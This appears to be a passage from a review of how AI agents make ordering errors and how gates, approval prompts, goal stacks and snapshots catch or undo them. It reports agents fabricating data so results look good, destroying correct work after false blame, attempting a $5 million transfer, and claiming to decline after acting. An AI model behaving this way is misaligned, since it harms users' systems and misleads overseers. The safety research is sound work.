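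#### Expertise and trust

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals as they used an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. The agent tended to invent this information from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the results looked excellent but were meaningless. Of the 15 submissions with a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

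Experts showed more than twice as much understanding of the finished work as novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. Eight of the 20 participants could not say whether the data recorded who had left. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result, but their work was no better. The study concerns finished work rather than plans, but it shows that people can overlook a missing prerequisite even when it is written down for them.

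Neither of the two larger experiments tested ordering errors. He and colleagues used no plan with steps in the wrong order, and their interface had no command for moving a step, though some participants asked for one. Ghosh and colleagues defined "misordered steps" as a category but put none in their tasks. Ma and colleagues also had participants improve a flawed plan without AI help, but they designed the study to compare people rather than types of error. It is therefore still an open question how often people catch a step in the wrong place.

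### What a reader can see on the page

Whether a reader can catch an error depends on what they need to know besides the plan.

| Error | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| The plan never uploads the archive | The goal |
| Switch comes before Copy | What the two steps do |
| Copy comes before Archive | That both need the same slot, and that only one is free |
| The credit card plan never looks up the full number | That the payment tool needs it |
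| "terraform apply" runs without the state file | Which computer holds the file |
| "terraform destroy" runs after the agent has unpacked an old state file | Which state file is active at that moment |

A reader can find the first two errors from the goal and the ordinary meaning of the steps. Finding the slot and card errors requires knowledge of how the system works. A manual or an experienced colleague could supply the rules, but someone still has to check how many slots are free.

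Reading the plan could not have revealed the missing state file in the DataTalks.Club incident, because a plan to run "terraform plan" and then "terraform apply" looks the same whether or not the file is present. A reviewer could have found the problem by checking the computer or reading Terraform's list of proposed changes. Unpacking the old state file created a different problem, because the result of a check made an hour earlier would no longer have been correct.

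### A plan format that shows dependencies

Most plans list only the steps, so the reader has to work out how they depend on each other. A more useful format also shows what each step needs, where that comes from and what the step uses up. The plan Copy, Switch, Archive, Upload would look like this:

| Step | Needs | Source | Uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | Old database, free slot | Start, start | Free slot |
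| 2. Switch | New database | Step 1 | – |
| 3. Archive | Old database, free slot | Start, start | Free slot |
| 4. Upload | Archive on server | Step 3 | Archive on server |

Steps 1 and 3 both use the slot that was free at the start, and no step between them frees it. A reader can see this conflict in the table without simulating the plan. The table also shows both steps involved, while a validator's error message would include only Archive. The table is a readable version of the causal links that planning programs use.

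Rezaeian and colleagues reject flawed plans before execution using a checklist with a similar basis. Every value a step uses must come from the user's request, the summary of the starting state or an earlier step. The checklist rejects plans that use a value before obtaining it or rely on one that is out of date. It also requires each change to be consistent with those made by earlier steps. This requirement would catch the conflict over the slot if the starting state recorded how many slots were free.

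The word "start" in the table can hide an unchecked assumption. Recording how and when somebody confirmed each starting fact, or marking it as unknown, would help. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it checks whether an operation is complete, with one label for contrary evidence and another for missing or ambiguous evidence. An entry such as "state file on this computer: unknown" would have given Grigorev a reason to look before approving the command.

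Some evidence suggests this format would help models, since Bohnet and colleagues got their largest gains when the reviewer checked prerequisites and wrote out each state. None of these studies tested it with people. The closest evidence is the benefit of asking about assumptions, but some participants in the experiment by He and colleagues already found ordinary plans too detailed. It may be better to show prerequisites and states only for steps that delete, overwrite or use up something.

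The extra columns can also be wrong. If a model fails to account for Copy filling the slot, it will leave that entry blank and the plan will look safe. When reliable tool descriptions exist, a program should fill in the columns from them, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the planner's account of what each step does.

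## Gates and recovery during a run

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong, because the agent may depart from it or the facts may change later. During the run, a gate (a check between the agent and its tools) can hold back a step before it takes effect, or someone can repair the damage afterwards. How much they can repair depends on what the agent has already done.

### Four classes of action

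Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Compensable | An action that makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
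| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues' paper concerns users who change their request during a run, but its classes apply equally to an agent that discovers its own mistake. The agent can always discard its notes and reasoning, so only its changes to the world make recovery difficult. When a completed step has to be undone, no planner can avoid the work of compensating for it if it is compensable, or fully meet the new request if it is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changes to the tools or the workflow can reduce these problems, for example by adding a cancel function, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until later.

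The argument follows almost directly from the definitions and applies only to steps already taken. A better planner can still avoid a costly step or postpone it.

On the server with one free slot, running Copy first makes the goal unreachable because none of the five available steps reverses it. Suppose the server also offered "Delete new", which removes the new database and frees the slot as long as traffic is still on the old one. An agent that ran Copy first could then return to the starting state and begin with Archive. After Switch, the agent would also need a way to send traffic back to the old database.

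The scheme also gives each action a fixed class, but on the server Copy is harmless after Upload and disastrous as the first step, so its class would have to depend on the state. Zhai and colleagues also use the share of a task's tools that fall into the first two classes to estimate how many such actions a run will contain. But that share doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, and an agent may call its one irreversible tool fifty times or never.

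Their recovery method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes what it can from that point and replans. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, it discarded an average of 0.78 actions per run, versus 11.41 for starting over. A model judge rated the results about equally (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5), though the method used more tokens than a restart. An average below one suggests that the user's change usually arrived right after the conflicting action, but ordering errors often surface many steps later, when there is more to undo.

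### Gates on destructive steps

The simplest gate stops only steps that look destructive. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such gates on agents that damage correct work after someone falsely blames that work for a fault. This problem differs from ordering errors, but the study is relevant because the harmful steps include deletions and rollbacks, which a gate against ordering errors would also have to stop.

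In each task, the agent has correct, finished work and evidence that supports it. The agent then receives a message blaming the work for a problem, and it cannot get the facts that would settle the matter. The agent should keep the work and ask for more evidence. In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

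Mao and colleagues tried three interventions:

- The *evidence rule* is a written instruction. The agent must present new, checkable evidence from its workspace before it deletes or reverses verified work.
- The *irreversible-action gate* intercepts the same destructive calls and holds them until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time.
- The *live-signal gate* blocks the next irreversible call only when the recent transcript looks as if the agent is accepting false blame or overlooking evidence.

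A language model scored each run 0, 0.5 or 1 for accepting the blame and, separately, for failing to use the evidence. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure harm, a program replayed a fixed set of events, such as connections to the website, and recorded the share that failed. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one event failed.

| Intervention | Accepted blame | Failed to use evidence | Average harm | Runs with any damage |
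|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 23.9 | 34.4 | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 16.3 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 13.2% |
| Irreversible-action gate | 21.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 11.9% |
| Live-signal gate | 17.1 | 12.3 | 8.9 | 10.8% |

The live-signal gate cut damage by 74%, but the written rule, which blocks nothing, cut it by 69%. Both figures combine results from GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 under four harnesses. Every accusation in the test was false, so the results don't show the interventions' drawbacks. A gate that blocked every change to the finished work would have prevented all the damage, but in real work it would also block justified repairs.

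*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) evaluates a gate that is closer to a prerequisite check. The gate pauses the agent when a required input is missing, when the agent can't confirm a fact the next step relies on, or when nobody has authorised a high-impact step. If a fact is unconfirmed, the agent makes one limited check and then either continues or hands over to a person. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, the gate blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised tasks. A pause for an unconfirmed fact could have helped in the DataTalks.Club incident, where nobody confirmed which state file was active.

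A gate on destructive steps can trigger after the goal has already become unreachable. In the plan Copy, Switch, Delete old, Archive, Upload, the gate allows Copy and Switch because neither deletes data, then asks for confirmation at Delete old. If the user refuses, the old database survives, but Copy has already made the goal unreachable unless somebody adds storage. To stop the plan at Copy, the gate would have to check that the goal stays reachable, as a search can do for a written plan.

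### Do agents pause by themselves?

An agent that recognised a dangerous step could stop without a gate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated business and personal software. In each pair, the agent should do one task, but the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

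Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The table shows six of the models on the high-stakes tasks. The last column counts only the pairs in which the model could do the ordinary version, which separates restraint from general ability.

| Model | Both versions right | Held back, if able to do the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 60.1% |
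| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.3% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 10.0% |

Each kind of task has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each pair once, so small differences mean little. Newer models may do better.

The models took no extra care before making changes. When they should have held back, they did so in 58.5% of tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that involved only a request for information. In three cases, a model tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped it.

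Some failures were ordering errors. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. They should have settled the new booking first, because cancelling removes the traveller's fallback. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have held back, it took the step or gave the answer and then said it was declining. Such a message could mislead a user who reads only the final reply.

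In 74% of failures on tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the run, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output. A gate that only shows the agent more information may therefore prevent fewer failures than one that blocks the step.

### What people approve

Many coding agents ask the user for approval before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

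In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated gate, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people protecting their own servers might do better. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

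Developers also report approving steps without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. People who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after the team adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers are self-reported.

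*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 113 participants in which a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Based on their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests show whether an action is reversible and that users be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. If someone can only refuse "Delete old" on the server, the agent may look for another way to delete the database.

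#### An automated reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that allows file reads and edits inside the project without review. For most other actions, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and, if it flags the action, reasons at length before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. This makes it less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or malicious text in a file.

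The gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against using the gate in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The missing tool outputs are a serious gap for ordering errors, because usually only they show whether the slot is free or which state file is active. Anthropic has since filled part of this gap by showing the reviewer the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The same approach could work for other risky commands if somebody works out which facts each one depends on.

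### Going back to an earlier goal

When a step fails because the agent never met a prerequisite, the agent often tries a slightly different version of the same step. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent keep a stack of goals, with the user's whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top.

1. When a goal reaches the top, after a failure or after a significant change, a language model judges whether the goal serves the whole task and whether its prerequisites hold.
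2. If a prerequisite is missing, it becomes a new goal on top of the stack. Once the agent has achieved it, the system removes it and returns to the goal below, called its parent.
3. If the current goal doesn't serve the task, the system drops it and returns to the parent.
4. After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model diagnoses the cause. The system then adds a missing prerequisite, retries or returns to the parent.

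In one test, the agent had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app, but the phone and payment services rejected its calls because it had not logged in. A plain ReAct agent alternated between unauthorised calls and badly formed logins until it ran out of steps, and passed one of ten checks. With the stack, the agent added "log in" as a goal after the first rejection and passed all ten.

The team compared the method with ReAct and with ReflAct, in which the agent reflects on its goal before each action. They tested all three on AppWorld (everyday tasks across several apps), ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). Each cell gives the success rates of ReAct, ReflAct and the new method, in that order.

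| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 17.3%, 22.6%, 35.7% | 48.8%, 47.6%, 50.0% | 60.1%, 61.3%, 66.1% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 8.6%, 13.2%, 30.7% | 30.2%, 28.5%, 31.7% | 56.1%, 48.7%, 60.0% |
| ALFWorld | 81.3%, 86.6%, 87.3% | 85.1%, 93.3%, 94.8% | 84.3%, 86.6%, 94.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 33.2%, 37.0%, 47.4% | 50.7%, 51.7%, 57.3% | 57.8%, 66.4%, 71.6% |

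The new method scored highest in every comparison, but some of the margins are very small. With GPT-4o, it solved two more of the 168 normal AppWorld tasks than ReAct did. The smallest model gained the most, and the study includes none of the strongest models of 2026, which may need less of this kind of help.

The stack can also hurt performance when the system manages it badly. Without the diagnosis step, GPT-4o solved 39.3% of the normal AppWorld tasks, well below plain ReAct. The method also uses more tokens because it makes extra model calls. With Qwen, it used about twice as many tokens per task as ReAct on the AppWorld challenge and about 2.4 times as many on ScienceWorld. It still used fewer tokens per solved task on the AppWorld challenge because it solved so many more tasks.

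Returning to a parent goal changes the agent's plan but not the world. On the server, this is enough to repair a missing step. If the agent runs Archive and then finds that Copy needs a free slot, it makes "free the slot" a new goal, achieves it with Upload, and can then run Copy. If the agent ran Copy first, the same procedure can make things worse, because the new goal would lead it to delete the unarchived database. The model might notice that this defeats the task, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the same model makes all the judgements.

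### Snapshots, dry runs and delayed deletion

An agent needs tools that preserve an earlier state if it is to undo the effects of its actions as well as repair its plan. A *snapshot* records the state so that someone can restore it later. *Delayed deletion* hides something and destroys it only after a waiting period or a final confirmation. A *dry run*, such as `terraform plan`, lists what a command would do without doing it. It makes nothing recoverable, but it gives the agent or a person a chance to stop before running the command.

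| Error | Dry run | Snapshot from before the step | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy runs first | Can show that the slot will fill, but not that Archive needs it | Recoverable | No help |
| Delete old runs after Copy and Switch | Can show that the database will disappear | Database recoverable, goal still unreachable | Database recoverable, goal still unreachable |
| A clean-up command deletes the wrong files | Helps if it lists the files | Recoverable | Recoverable |
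| The agent sends a secret to a stranger | Can show the recipient | Not recoverable | No help |

In the second row, the agent takes the snapshot too late to save the goal because the snapshot already contains the copy that fills the slot. An agent that takes snapshots only before deletions would have this problem. A snapshot taken before step one would save both the data and the goal.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so these shares may not be typical.

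The team then built YoloFS, a file system that holds back every change an agent makes, including deletions, until the user accepts it. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files have changed. It asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because a snapshot cannot undo a read.

In 11 small test projects, a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documents. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, for example when a deployment script deleted the source code. The user could still reject those changes in the final review, but only if they noticed them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average,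 compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and success rates were about the same.

YoloFS covers only files that the agent reaches through it. In the DataTalks.Club incident, it could have flagged and restored the overwritten state file, but "terraform destroy" acted on Amazon's servers, where YoloFS would have had no effect.

Restoring a whole system from a snapshot discards every change made since the snapshot was taken, including other people's work. If the new database has been taking traffic, its users' latest changes are lost too. A snapshot also needs space, and storing it in the server's only free slot would block Archive just as Copy does, so it has to go somewhere else.

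Delayed deletion similarly conflicts with the need to free storage. The old database takes up space for as long as it can be restored, so "Delete old" can't free the slot until the waiting period ends. An agent that deletes something to make room will find the disk still full. If it then empties the recycle bin to free the space, the deleted data can no longer be restored.
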